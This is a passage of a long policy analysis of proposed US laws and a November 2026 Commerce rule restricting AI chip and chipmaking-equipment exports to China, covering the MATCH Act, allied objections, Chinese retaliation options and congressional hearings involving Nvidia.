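Foreign buyers might prefer a Chinese chip to an American one that reports its location for the benefit of the US government. A ministry or a bank could object to a record of where its chips are, even if the software were secure. If many buyers switched, the United States would lose sales and be unable to track the Chinese chips that replaced American ones.

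The June text includes a safeguard against this. Commerce would compare American and foreign chips every year and could waive the requirements only if it found that they unduly burdened American competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security, and that its existing powers could not deal with competition from foreign chips. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis. An administration that disliked the Act might still use the waiver, because Congress would have no special procedure to stop it.

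Few customers could switch to Chinese chips for now, because China makes few AI chips and its own companies probably buy most of them. The risk will grow if Chinese production does. Buyers with nothing to hide might also accept the checks willingly if Commerce gave them faster licenses in exchange, as the sponsors proposed. The June text calls only for recommendations on this, and in November BIS instead extended its license requirement to Malaysia, Singapore and other countries where many of these buyers operate.

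## The MATCH Act: controls on the machines that make chips

The MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act) would restrict China's access to the machines it needs to make its own chips, including machines from the Netherlands and Japan. The AI OVERWATCH Act and the Chip Security Act concern finished chips, but a ban on selling Nvidia chips would matter much less if Chinese factories could produce similar ones in large numbers. Elizabeth Warren, who supports all three bills, summed up the logic as "Don't send chips to China, don't send equipment to make those chips to China", according to Faisal.

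### Sponsors and votes

Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, introduced the House bill, H.R. 8170, on April 2, 2026 with five Republican and five Democratic cosponsors. By June it had 19 Republican and nine Democratic cosponsors, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). Pete Ricketts introduced the Senate bill, S. 4281, on April 13 with Andy Kim, Jim Risch and Chuck Schumer.

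The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a narrower version of the MATCH Act on April 22 by 36 votes to 8 (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *4/22/2026 Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026)). The committee had passed the AI OVERWATCH Act with two votes against and the Chip Security Act with none, so the MATCH Act drew the most votes against of the three bills. In June, Baumgartner offered it as an amendment to the House defense bill.

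### How many AI chips China can make

Estimates of China's output count different things, but all are low. The Institute for Progress's figure of 1 to 4 percent of American output covers all Chinese AI chips, while Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations compared only Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, with Nvidia. He estimated Huawei's output at about 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 and expected that share to fall to about 2 percent by 2027 because Nvidia was growing faster. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. By May 2026, his agency had approved the export of more than four times that many American chips to China.

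These figures support the bill's premise that manufacturing is China's weak point. The bill could slow the expansion of Chinese factories and make their existing machines harder to maintain, but it would not take away the many foreign machines they already own. Brian Mast therefore overstated what the bill can do when he said, after his committee approved it, "Without these tools, China can't make their own chips" (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026)).

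In October 2025 the House select committee on China reported that Chinese customers had bought $38 billion of chipmaking equipment in 2024 from the five largest toolmakers: ASML of the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron of Japan, and the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. That was 66 percent more than in 2022, the year the main US restrictions began. Most of the sales were legal.

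### The machines and what China can still buy

A chip factory, or fab, builds chips in layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. For each layer, a deposition machine adds a thin film of material. A lithography machine then projects the circuit pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, and an etching machine removes the material that the pattern leaves exposed. The fab repeats these steps dozens of times. Finer patterns let the fab fit more transistors, the tiny switches that do the calculating, on each chip.

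Lithography is the hardest of these steps to replace, and ASML dominates it. Its most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers. Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, typically at 193 nanometers. The best of these are immersion machines, which put water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. Chinese chipmakers have no EUV machines, so they make their most advanced chips by exposing the same layer several times on an immersion machine. This is slower and ruins more chips, but it works, so immersion machines are the bill's most important target.

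| Machine | What China can buy now | Under the House committee's text |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | None; ASML has never shipped one there | No change |
| Immersion DUV lithography | Some models, under Dutch export limits | Presumption of denial for the whole country |
| Older DUV lithography | Generally available | Barred from listed fabs |
| Deposition and etching | Many types, with US limits on the most advanced | Barred from listed fabs; the most advanced types face a presumption of denial for the whole country |

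The countrywide limits address a weakness in controls that apply only to particular fabs. A Chinese company can order a machine for a fab that makes ordinary chips and then move it to one that makes advanced chips. According to Senate Democrats, Ricketts complained that export controls had become a "patchwork" that Beijing gets around with front companies.

The bill exempts fabs already operating in China that belong to companies based elsewhere, such as Samsung's memory chip factory in Xi'an.

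### Why servicing matters as much as sales

A lithography machine has to align each layer of a chip with the one beneath it to within a few nanometers, and it drifts out of adjustment as it runs. The manufacturer's engineers recalibrate it, replace worn parts and update its software. Without them, a fab could keep running for a time with its own staff and spare parts, but its machines would probably break down more often and it would make fewer usable chips. Unlike a ban on sales, which affects only future capacity, a ban on servicing can therefore reduce the capacity a fab already has.

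The bill defines servicing broadly to include installation, repair, training and process advice, whether the engineer is in the fab or on a video call from the Netherlands. The rules on sales cover spare parts because they are goods.

### How American rules reach ASML and Tokyo Electron

US export law can already apply to a machine built abroad because of its American content or American technology, the same two grounds that apply to Nvidia's Taiwanese-made chips. For most goods going to China, the content test applies if controlled American parts make up more than 25 percent of their value. The technology test, known as the foreign direct product rule, can apply even to a machine with no American parts. BIS has exempted equipment from the Netherlands, Japan and some other allies from parts of this rule, in effect leaving those governments to control the sales.

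The MATCH Act would extend Commerce's reach to nearly every chipmaking machine in the world. The committee text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), covers any foreign product that has more than zero percent controlled American content or contains a chip presumably designed or made with American technology, software or equipment. If Tokyo Electron built an etching machine in Japan with 5 percent American content, the machine would fall below the usual 25 percent threshold, but the new definition would cover it. The definition would still cover the machine if the company replaced every American part, because the machine's electronics would contain chips.

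Commerce could also forbid suppliers to sell essential parts for machines bound for a listed fab. ASML is exposed to this because it makes light sources in San Diego for its machines. On servicing, the bill cites section 764.2, which bans knowingly dealing with items involved in a violation, including repairing them. A Dutch engineer who repaired a machine that a Chinese fab had obtained illegally could therefore break American law without entering the United States.

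### What partners would have to do, and by when

Under the committee text, the process would run as follows:

1. Within 90 days of enactment, BIS and the State Department, working with the Energy and Defense departments, list the "chokepoint" machines and the fabs to control. A chokepoint machine is one that neither China nor another country of concern makes in high volume and at comparable quality. The list must include immersion DUV machines.
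2. Meanwhile, they ask the governments of supplier countries to adopt matching controls, and they report to Congress on the talks by day 120.
3. By day 240 they either certify that every supplier country has controls with "the same practical effect" or send Congress a list of those that don't.
4. Unless they certify this, Commerce has to control the exports of the countries on the list itself. It must apply a presumption of denial to chokepoint machines for anywhere in China, prohibit sales to the listed fabs and require licenses for servicing there.
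5. If a country later adopts the controls, the United States may lift its own for that country's exports. If the country then weakens them, it has to restore the American ones within 60 days.

The listed fabs would include those that US controls already restrict at SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, and at the memory chipmakers CXMT and YMTC. The list would also include Chinese companies that build chipmaking machines, which could otherwise use foreign parts to develop replacements for the machines China can no longer buy.

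The bill leaves the administration some room to avoid a confrontation. Administration officials would decide whether allied rules have the same practical effect, and they could interpret that standard loosely enough to accept weak Dutch controls. Under the June text from the House Rules Committee, they could also submit their certification confidentially, so outsiders could not check their reasoning. The controls would expire after five years unless Congress renewed them.

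### How the bill became softer

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), the version that Baumgartner introduced on April 2, was much harsher. It effectively banned servicing machines at covered fabs by requiring a license and having officials refuse every application. It also named Huawei and another chipmaker, Hua Hong, and extended the restrictions to companies that had only a joint venture or research agreement with a covered firm.

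Manufacturers in the United States and abroad objected, and one expert described the bill as a "runaway train". Two weeks later Baumgartner prepared a narrower version, as Karen Freifeld reported for Reuters. It dropped the countrywide limits on cryogenic etching machines, which Lam Research and Tokyo Electron make, but kept those on immersion DUV machines.

| | Introduced, April 2026 | House committee text, April 2026 | Negotiated version, December 2026, as Faisal reported it |
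|---|---|---|---|
| Time for partners to align | 150 days | 240 days | 150 days |
| Possible extension | 90 days | 60 days | Not reported |
| Sales to listed fabs | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial | Restricted |
| Servicing | License required, with a policy of denial | License required | US permission required |

Faisal attributes the change on servicing to the negotiations over the defense bill, but it was already in the House text by April. That text requires a license for servicing but no longer requires officials to deny one. Another clause requires them to review servicing applications "under the same standard". This probably means that American and allied authorities should judge applications alike, but it could also refer to the presumption of denial in the preceding clause.

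The concession may also be smaller than it looks. Under the committee text, ASML could get permission to send an engineer to a listed fab, but the ban on sales would still stop it from sending a replacement part. It is unclear whether the December version does the same, because its wording has not been released.

The reported 150 days matches the original bill, not the House committee's text. If the defense bill became law on December 31, 2026, partners would have until May 30, 2027 under the original bill's deadline and until August 28 under the House committee's. The difference could decide whether an ally complies in time. The Netherlands announced its limits on DUV exports in March 2023 and put them into effect almost six months later, in September. A longer deadline also gives Chinese fabs more time to stockpile machines, a risk noted in the House text.

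### The objections of allies and toolmakers

The Dutch government objects mainly to the bill's reach. A foreign ministry spokesperson said each country should set its own export rules and called "extraterritorial measures" "unacceptable between partners", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. The European Union's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said allies should agree on export controls through consultation. A senior European official said the White House had answered the EU's complaints by calling the bill an initiative of Congress, according to 葉 (2026), in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*. Beijing condemned all three bills as harmful to global supply chains and has separately threatened to retaliate.

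The sponsors reply that the bill starts with diplomacy, and Kim said it would reinforce efforts to build a united front with allies. That answers only part of the objection, because allied governments would be negotiating under a threat. They would have 150 days to agree before Washington imposed the controls anyway. The sponsors' better argument is that if American toolmakers must refuse a Chinese order that ASML or Tokyo Electron can accept, the American company loses the sale and China still gets a machine. US toolmakers have complained for years that allied controls are looser than their own.

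ASML has the most at stake commercially. China accounted for almost a third of its revenue in 2025, and the company expects about 20 percent in 2026. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimated that up to $9 billion in sales was at risk. JPMorgan estimated that the controls could reduce ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 percent. If China still accounts for about 20 percent of revenue by then, ASML would lose roughly half of its Chinese business. Tokyo Electron and the Japanese lithography companies Nikon and Canon face the same rules. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* lists Nikon and Canon with ASML among the bill's main targets.

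ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has argued that limiting sales would only push Chinese rivals to develop their own machines faster. Huang made the same argument about AI chips, and it has some merit here too, because a Chinese toolmaker gains customers when a fab can't buy from ASML. But China was already trying to replace foreign equipment while it could still buy most of it. The bill also tries to slow that work by cutting Chinese toolmakers off from foreign parts. Its annual reviews could remove a machine from the chokepoint list once China can make an equivalent, but not the machines on the minimum list in the bill's text, which includes immersion machines.

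### A tools bill carried by a scandal about chips

None of the allegations about Huang or Megaspeed concern chipmaking tools. Nvidia designs chips and pays other companies to make them, and Megaspeed bought finished chips, so the MATCH Act would not have stopped its purchases. Better screening of Nvidia's customers would not affect what ASML sells to SMIC.

The bill advanced with the other two because the same lawmakers wanted all three. *Tech* (2026), a July newsletter item that Jim Banks's office reposted, described them as the top priorities of members of both parties who wanted to deny China AI chips and the equipment to make them. By then Senate leaders had agreed to put all three in the defense bill, more than three months before the first report on Huang. The item also noted that the lobbying against each bill differed.

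The scandal then helped the whole package. Stanciuc reported in November that the MATCH Act had gained support in Washington since the reports about Huang. Still, it remained the easiest of the three to separate from the package, because its costs fall largely on allies and the scandal gave no direct reason to pass it. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, said the bill was too broad and might have to wait until 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026), published on December 8. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, was due in Washington that week to argue against it.

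## How the Trump administration and Beijing responded in November

The Trump administration responded to the scandal by imposing its own new restrictions rather than supporting the bills in Congress. On November 16, 2026, four days after Nvidia announced Huang's resignation, BIS issued a rule on Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips. A week later, it put Megaspeed on the Entity List. Beijing denied the spying allegation. In July, it had warned Washington against the three bills.

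### What the November rule changed

The gap in the rules went back to January 2009, when BIS issued an opinion that export controls did not cover computing power provided over a network. It confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). But BIS confirmed in June guidance that physical deliveries of advanced chips to a company with Chinese headquarters or a Chinese parent still needed a license, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

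The Bureau of Industry and Security closed the remote-access gap by controlling the chips rather than the rental service. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a supplier to get a license if it knows that a chip will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another embargoed country. As elsewhere in export law, knowledge includes being aware that this is highly probable. The requirement also applies if the chips' use changes later, so a data center that bought chips to serve local customers would need a license before renting a significant amount of computing power to Alibaba.

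"Significant" means a combined TPP of more than 12,000,000, at one data center or across several that operate as a unit, according to Morrison Foerster. Dividing by the TPP of each chip shows how many it takes to exceed that:

- H200: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96, so 758 chips
- B200: 12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 = 333.3, so 334 chips
- B300: 12,000,000 ÷ 54,000 = 222.2, so 223 chips

These numbers are far below what the largest training runs use, so the rule also covers much smaller projects. A Chinese developer might still try to stay under the limit by renting a few hundred chips at each of several unconnected data centers. That could work for running models, because each request can go to a different site, but it is much less practical for training a large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly.

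Under the rule, BIS will review license applications case by case, so it could still approve large rentals to Chinese companies. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that picks which videos or products to show a user, because it did not consider them the same kind of threat. But a recommender system can run on the same chips as a language model, so enforcing the exemption depends on someone checking what the tenant uses them for.

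The rule came into force on November 19, when the Federal Register published it, though news reports said it took effect immediately. Data centers that already provided significant computing power to Chinese companies have until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster called some of BIS's claims about the legal status of those earlier deals "contestable". Providers could reasonably have relied on the 2009 opinion when they signed the deals. The public can comment on the rule until January 19, 2027.

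BIS required licenses for the five countries where it saw a high risk of diversion and warned that governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status under US export rules. The rule also gives chip factories fewer ways to show that a chip they make for certain foreign designers is not a restricted AI chip.

Alongside the tighter controls, BIS formally repealed the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required licenses for AI chips worldwide and controlled exports of some model weights. The repeal changed little in practice because BIS had never enforced the rule.

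### How the rule differs from the bills

The rule and the three bills mostly deal with different problems.

| Subject | November rule | Proposals in Congress |
|---|---|---|
| H200 sales to China | No change | AI OVERWATCH Act: 30 days for Congress to review licenses |
| Blackwell sales to China | No change | AI OVERWATCH Act: no licenses for at least 18 months in the negotiated version |
| Diversion through third countries | Licenses for five more countries | Chip Security Act: regular checks on exported chips |
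| Remote access | License above the threshold | Remote Access Security Act; also part of the negotiated AI OVERWATCH text |
| Chipmaking machines | Not covered | MATCH Act: limits on sales and servicing |

The bill closest to the BIS rule is the Remote Access Security Act, which Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced in 2025. The House has passed it, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. The bill would bring remote access itself under export control law. BIS had to base its rule on its power over the chips, which makes the rule easier to challenge.

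### Who wrote the rule

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security normally writes its own rules, but its press release described this one as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy. Politico reported the same day that Commerce acted after the White House stepped in.

Commerce was in a weak position by then. According to *Trump's inner circle throws Howard Lutnick under the bus* (Mollman, 2026), Reuters reported on November 12 that senior White House officials were discussing whether to push Lutnick out. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went on television and blamed Commerce for the delay in listing Megaspeed. The press release could therefore reflect Bessent taking credit for the rule, or Commerce making clear that the rule was not its idea. Either way, it officially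 confirms that other parts of the administration took over work that belongs to BIS.

Officials were working on the rule before the scandal, as The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access* had reported by August 2026. Shortly before the release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* noted that the rule could help the department push back on criticism. The rule amends ten parts of the export regulations, and officials are unlikely to have drafted all those changes in the 18 days after the first report on Huang. The scandal probably affected the rule's timing and who had the final say over it more than whether it was issued.

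### What the administration said

Officials presented their policy as consistent, and BIS called the new control "a logical extension of existing controls" on physical deliveries. That fairly describes the aim, but the rule also narrowed a position BIS had held for 17 years. The administration had changed its policy on sales to China three times between April 2025 and January 2026.

On November 20, the day after Brian Mast released the licensing records, Bessent told CNBC that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that the government had curtailed remote access. He saw no need for further limits on sales of older Nvidia chips to China, according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). This was hard to reconcile with his remark a week earlier that China should get nothing better than an H100, since BIS could still license the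 H200. The contradiction remained after Nvidia halted shipments, though it was less urgent.

BIS responded to Mast's release by claiming a "long track record of transparency with Congress" about H200 licenses. Mast had the records, so BIS may well have kept the committees informed, but the public did not see the records until he released them.

Kevin Hassett, a senior economic adviser to Trump, spoke of stricter procedures for the next generation of chips. Those procedures could still allow licenses, but the negotiated AI OVERWATCH text would rule them out for Blackwell-class chips.

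Trump personally defended Huang. He said he believed Huang, who had told him he did not know anyone suspected the woman of espionage, IANS reported. Trump's belief adds little to the evidence, because it rests on Huang's word and Trump was also pressing Nvidia's board to take Huang back. Trump was better placed to say whether the government had warned Huang, since officials had reportedly briefed Trump on the relationship in May.

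As of early December, the White House had not publicly endorsed any of the three bills. Bessent's remarks suggest that it might prefer not to because, if the restrictions are already right, a law would mainly limit the president's freedom to change them.

### Trump's trip and the controls that waited

Trump left for Asia on November 16, the day BIS issued the rule. China was hosting that year's Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen, and Trump expected to meet Xi for the third time in 2026. Bessent, who traveled with him, was back in Washington by November 20. His remarks that day suggest there was no new bargain over chips, because he said the remote access rule, rather than a promise from Beijing, made further restrictions unnecessary.

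The rule is the best evidence against the idea that Trump held back new controls for the sake of the trip, since the administration could have waited a week to avoid friction before the meeting with Xi. But it did delay two other measures.

The affiliates rule of September 2025 extends Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended the rule that November for one year. The suspension was due to end on November 9, 2026, a week before Trump left on his trip. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged it until January 10, 2027. In the same week, according to an IANS headline, the United States extended 178 exemptions from its tariffs on Chinese goods until January 9. The nearly identical dates suggest that officials were prolonging the whole trade truce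 for two months rather than making a separate decision about export controls. A link to the trip is plausible, but it is an inference.

While the affiliates rule is suspended, BIS has to name each Megaspeed subsidiary it wants to restrict, as it did when it listed seven companies on November 23. A new subsidiary would not automatically fall under the restrictions.

That listing, which included a subsidiary of Alibaba, was the second measure. BIS filed it three days after Bessent returned to Washington, although other departments had wanted it for months. On the day Trump left, he suggested that Lutnick might have put off restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said, "I understand both sides of it," ABC News reported. His remarks support the claim by Curi and Caputo's sources that Lutnick feared escalating the trade war, but they do not show that anyone timed the listing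 around the meeting with Xi. The listing also came hours after Nvidia reinstated Huang, so domestic criticism could explain the date equally well.

### Beijing's denial and its warning

Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the accusations about Huang groundless and an attempt to smear Beijing, according to IANS. The denial is weak evidence either way, because Beijing would probably deny such an operation whether or not it had run one. American officials have not published the intelligence behind their claim, so Beijing had nothing specific to rebut.

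China issued its main warning against the three bills in July, more than three months before the scandal, after reports that Senate leaders would add them to the defense bill. Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, said Beijing firmly rejected "inserting negative content about China" into the defense bill. He warned that "arbitrary disruption and damage" to global supply chains served nobody's interest (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). He also told the United States to stop "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology.

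Liu did not say what China would do if the bills passed, which left Beijing free to choose its response later. American lawmakers had to judge the risk from China's past actions.

### How China could retaliate

China's strongest means of retaliation is its control of rare earths, a group of metals that manufacturers need for powerful magnets, motors and some parts of chipmaking machines. China refines about 90% of the world's supply. In April 2025 it responded to Trump's tariffs by requiring export licenses for seven of these metals, and some carmakers soon had to stop production for lack of magnets.

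On October 9, 2025, nine days after BIS published the affiliates rule, Beijing greatly expanded its export controls. It added five more metals and claimed authority over foreign-made products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of the value. Exports for making the most advanced chips would need case-by-case approval. The 0.1 percent rule resembled the American rules on foreign-made goods that the MATCH Act would extend, but with China deciding who could buy. Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff. After he and Xi met in South Korea on October 30, China suspended the October rules for a year but kept the April licensing system, and the United States suspended the affiliates rule.

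Beijing can also investigate American companies. In September 2025 its market regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken antitrust law in connection with its 2020 purchase of Mellanox, an Israeli-American maker of networking equipment. The regulator announced this during trade talks between American and Chinese officials in Madrid. A month later it began investigating the chipmaker Qualcomm over another acquisition. Chinese antitrust law allows fines of up to 10 percent of a company's annual sales, and an investigation can create uncertainty for years before any fine. The White House said that China agreed to stop investigating American chip companies as part of the 2025 truce, but the regulator could open new investigations.

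China's third option is to refuse American chips, as it did in January 2026 when customs officials kept the H200 out. Refusing them gives Beijing little influence over the bills' sponsors, who want fewer chips to reach China anyway. It matters more to Nvidia and to the administration, which collects a 25 percent tariff on the chips. Nvidia stopped its licensed shipments in November, which left China few chips to refuse.

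Rare earth cutoffs are therefore the serious threat, but they hurt China too. Each one gives foreign buyers another reason to pay for mines and refineries elsewhere. Beijing might also hesitate to end a truce that protects its exporters from higher tariffs, particularly over a bill that Trump had not asked for.

### Whether the warning changed anything in Washington

There is little sign that Beijing's opposition influenced Congress. Senate leaders kept all three bills in the defense bill after the Chinese embassy's statement in July, and the versions negotiators had reached by early December still contained a Blackwell ban and controls on chipmaking machines. Lawmakers did soften the MATCH Act, but that was in April, after manufacturers complained.

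The executive branch has been more responsive to Chinese pressure. The clearest case is the October 2025 exchange, in which BIS suspended a rule it had published weeks earlier and China suspended its countermeasures in return. Curi and Caputo also cite a report that the administration held off blacklisting the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies that officials considered security risks. They say national security officials are increasingly frustrated by decisions to avoid antagonizing Beijing.

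In November, the administration restricted remote access and blacklisted an Alibaba subsidiary within eight days, which does not fit that pattern neatly. Commerce was under attack from Congress and from within the cabinet at the time, so domestic pressure may have temporarily outweighed the fear of retaliation. The administration will face the same choice by January 10, 2027, when the suspension of the affiliates rule expires, a week after the new Congress is due to convene.

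## Records demands and hearings, November and December 2026

Republicans controlled the committees in late 2026, so they could back their requests to Nvidia and the Commerce Department with subpoenas. Democrats could not issue subpoenas before January, and most of their letters asked officials to preserve records until then.

### The House letters and the summons to Huang

On November 5, a week after the first report on Huang, the Republican chairs of three House committees asked him to give a closed-door briefing on November 18. They were John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China, Brian Mast of Foreign Affairs and Rick Crawford of Intelligence. Huang had until November 11 to accept or offer another date, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Seek Briefing from Jensen Huang* (2026). The chairs wanted to know about his contacts with the Megaspeed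 executive and Nvidia's protections against espionage.

They wrote again on November 12, the day Nvidia announced his resignation. This time they also wrote to Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS. They asked Huang and Teter for transcribed interviews instead of a briefing. A witness has less control over what to present in a transcribed interview, because members and staff ask the questions and a stenographer records every answer. Lying in such an interview can be a crime even if the witness is not under oath.

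The chairs gave both men until 8 p.m. the next day to accept. If Huang refused, the Foreign Affairs Committee would subpoena him to testify "in a format of the committee's choosing", according to ABC News' *House and Senate Republicans call on Howard Lutnick, Jensen Huang to testify* (2026). That could have meant a public hearing. The chairs wanted to ask Teter about chip smuggling, foreign militaries' use of Nvidia products, and reports that Nvidia had interfered in export policy and investigations.

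In the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Send Second Request to Jensen Huang* (2026), the three chairmen called the affair a "prime example" of why Congress had to pass the three bills and the Remote Access Security Act in the defense bill. They were looking for facts to support bills they already favored, though that doesn't make their questions unfair.

Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, asked Huang to testify in public on December 3 and threatened a subpoena. In June Huang had turned down an invitation to the committee's hearing on AI, and Elizabeth Warren had complained that Americans deserved answers "in a public forum", according to the committee's *Warren Statement on NVIDIA President & CEO Jensen Huang's Declination to Testify* (2026). In November Huang accepted both the House and Senate requests.

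Scott also summoned Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose spokesperson said on November 13 that he had "proactively agreed" to appear. At a committee meeting on November 19, John Kennedy of Louisiana asked Scott to question Lutnick, Kessler and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent together. Scott said he would be happy to arrange it, according to China Money Network's *China Chip Controls Put Nvidia Leadership and U.S. Policy Under Congressional Scrutiny* (2026). A joint session would be a good test of the secretaries' accounts of the delay in listing Megaspeed, because each would have to answer in front of the other.

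The inquiry also spread to committees that don't normally handle export controls. On November 18, Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, asked Nvidia and the Commerce Department for briefings. The committee's *Chairman Guthrie Requests Briefings from Nvidia and Department of Commerce Over Megaspeed* quotes his questions about Nvidia's compliance with export law and the strength of its security controls.

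### What Democrats asked officials to preserve

On November 11 Warren and Chris Coons of Delaware wrote to Lutnick, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Stephen Miller, the White House chief of staff. They asked for written confirmation by November 17 that all three offices had ordered staff to preserve records, and for a briefing on the risks to national security. The letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), lists records that would bear on most of the disputed events, including:

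- the intelligence memo that reportedly circulated before Trump's trip to China in May 2026
- any analysis of whether to warn Nvidia's leaders that a foreign intelligence service was targeting them
- Teter's emails with Kessler in August 2025, and a reported call between them about Singapore's detention of a Megaspeed executive
- records of the transfer or suspension of Commerce's Megaspeed investigation, including counts of chips at sites in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia or elsewhere
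- communications about Lutnick's invitation for Huang to meet Trump at Mar-a-Lago in April 2025, the month the government restricted the H20

The chip counts could be the most useful of these for establishing whether diversion took place.

A day later, Ron Wyden of Oregon and Richard Neal of Massachusetts, the senior Democrats on the two committees that write tax law, announced their own investigation. They asked Lutnick to preserve records of Nvidia's license applications, his department's communications with the company, and the tariff on chips bound for China. In their letter, published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026), they call the tariff an apparent export tax in disguise. The law behind it, Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. Wyden and Neal object that the H200s enter the United States only for a security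 review before they go on to China. The objection is serious even though the tariff is formally a tax on imports, because the chips are imported only to meet the government's own requirement.

House Democrats Sydney Kamlager-Dove of California and Gregory Meeks asked for copies of the Commerce Department's communications with Nvidia about Megaspeed, and for written answers by December 1, according to EconoTimes' *House Democrats Seek Nvidia Records in Megaspeed Export Probe* (2026).

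### Warren's demand under the Export Control Reform Act

Warren had used a stronger tool on July 23, three months before the scandal. In a letter to Kessler, she invoked a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It requires Commerce to give a congressional committee with jurisdiction over the subject "[a]ny information obtained at any time" under the export regulations "upon the request of the chairman or ranking minority member" (the committee's senior member from the party out of power). Senate Banking has jurisdiction over export controls.

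Warren's demand concerned chip factories, not Nvidia or Megaspeed. Huawei had used a front company to order potentially millions of advanced chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's best chips. In January 2025 BIS responded with a rule that a factory must presume an advanced chip needs an export license unless the factory carries out certain checks on the customer. The presumption works only where a license requirement exists. According to Warren, the Trump administration removed that requirement for much of the world by saying it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. A front company in a third country could then order chips as Huawei's had. The Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026) says she demanded documents and information about this and related loopholes, and criticized Kessler for failing to confirm that BIS was enforcing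 the worldwide requirement.

Commerce does not appear to have answered her publicly. BIS's November rule addressed part of the problem, but the gap may remain in countries where sellers still need no license.

A request under the 2018 act is stronger than a preservation letter but weaker than a subpoena.

| | Preservation letter | Request under the 2018 act | Subpoena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Any member | A committee's chair or senior minority member | The committee, or a chair it has authorized |
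| What it can obtain | No records; it asks officials to keep them | Information that Commerce obtained under the export regulations | Testimony and records relevant to the committee's work |
| If the recipient refuses | No penalty for ignoring the letter itself | No penalty in the act | Contempt proceedings or a lawsuit |

The statute helped Democrats in 2026 mainly because Warren could request information without Scott's consent. Meeks, as the senior Democrat on House Foreign Affairs, has the same right. But the words "information obtained" fit license applications and company reports much better than emails among officials about whether to pause an investigation. Democrats would probably need a subpoena to get those emails. Courts have not settled whether members of the minority can sue an agency that ignores this kind of request.

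Preservation letters add little to officials' legal duties, since federal records acts already forbid them to destroy most of the documents that Warren and Coons listed. But the letters make it harder for an official to claim later that nobody knew the records mattered. From January, Democrats could subpoena any records that officials had kept.

### The House interviews of December 1 and 2

Members of the Foreign Affairs and China committees questioned Huang behind closed doors for more than 11 hours on December 1 and interviewed Teter the next day. One of the House chairs said afterward that Teter had "absolutely contradicted" Huang, according to a Newsweek story linked by Mollman and Feldman.

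The clearest public contradiction is over whether Teter immediately told Huang that Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed. Either man could have misremembered a conversation from 18 months earlier, but Huang would have had good reason to remember it, because Megaspeed had bought billions of dollars of Nvidia's hardware and he knew its chief executive well.

Both sessions were closed, so the public knows about them mainly from what participants said later. Members of Congress tend to repeat the answers that help their case. Transcripts would show whether the contradiction was as direct as the chair suggested.

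### Huang before the Senate

Huang was the only witness at the Senate Banking hearing on December 3. Senators from both parties questioned him for more than three hours, according to *Senate Votes to Subpoena Lutnick if He Skips Dec. 17 Hearing* (Faisal, 2026).

Scott said he wanted to learn "who knew what and when they knew it". His opening statement, in the transcript from Hendrix, lists smuggling, intermediaries in third countries, and remote access as ways around the export rules. He said national security was "still being jeopardized" and told Huang he could join "the cleanup crew or the coverup crew". He also said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all related records, however tangential.

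Warren accused Huang of having "repeatedly lied to the American people" and to investors, and perhaps to regulators, in order to justify his sales to China. She was probably referring in part to his claim in May 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion".

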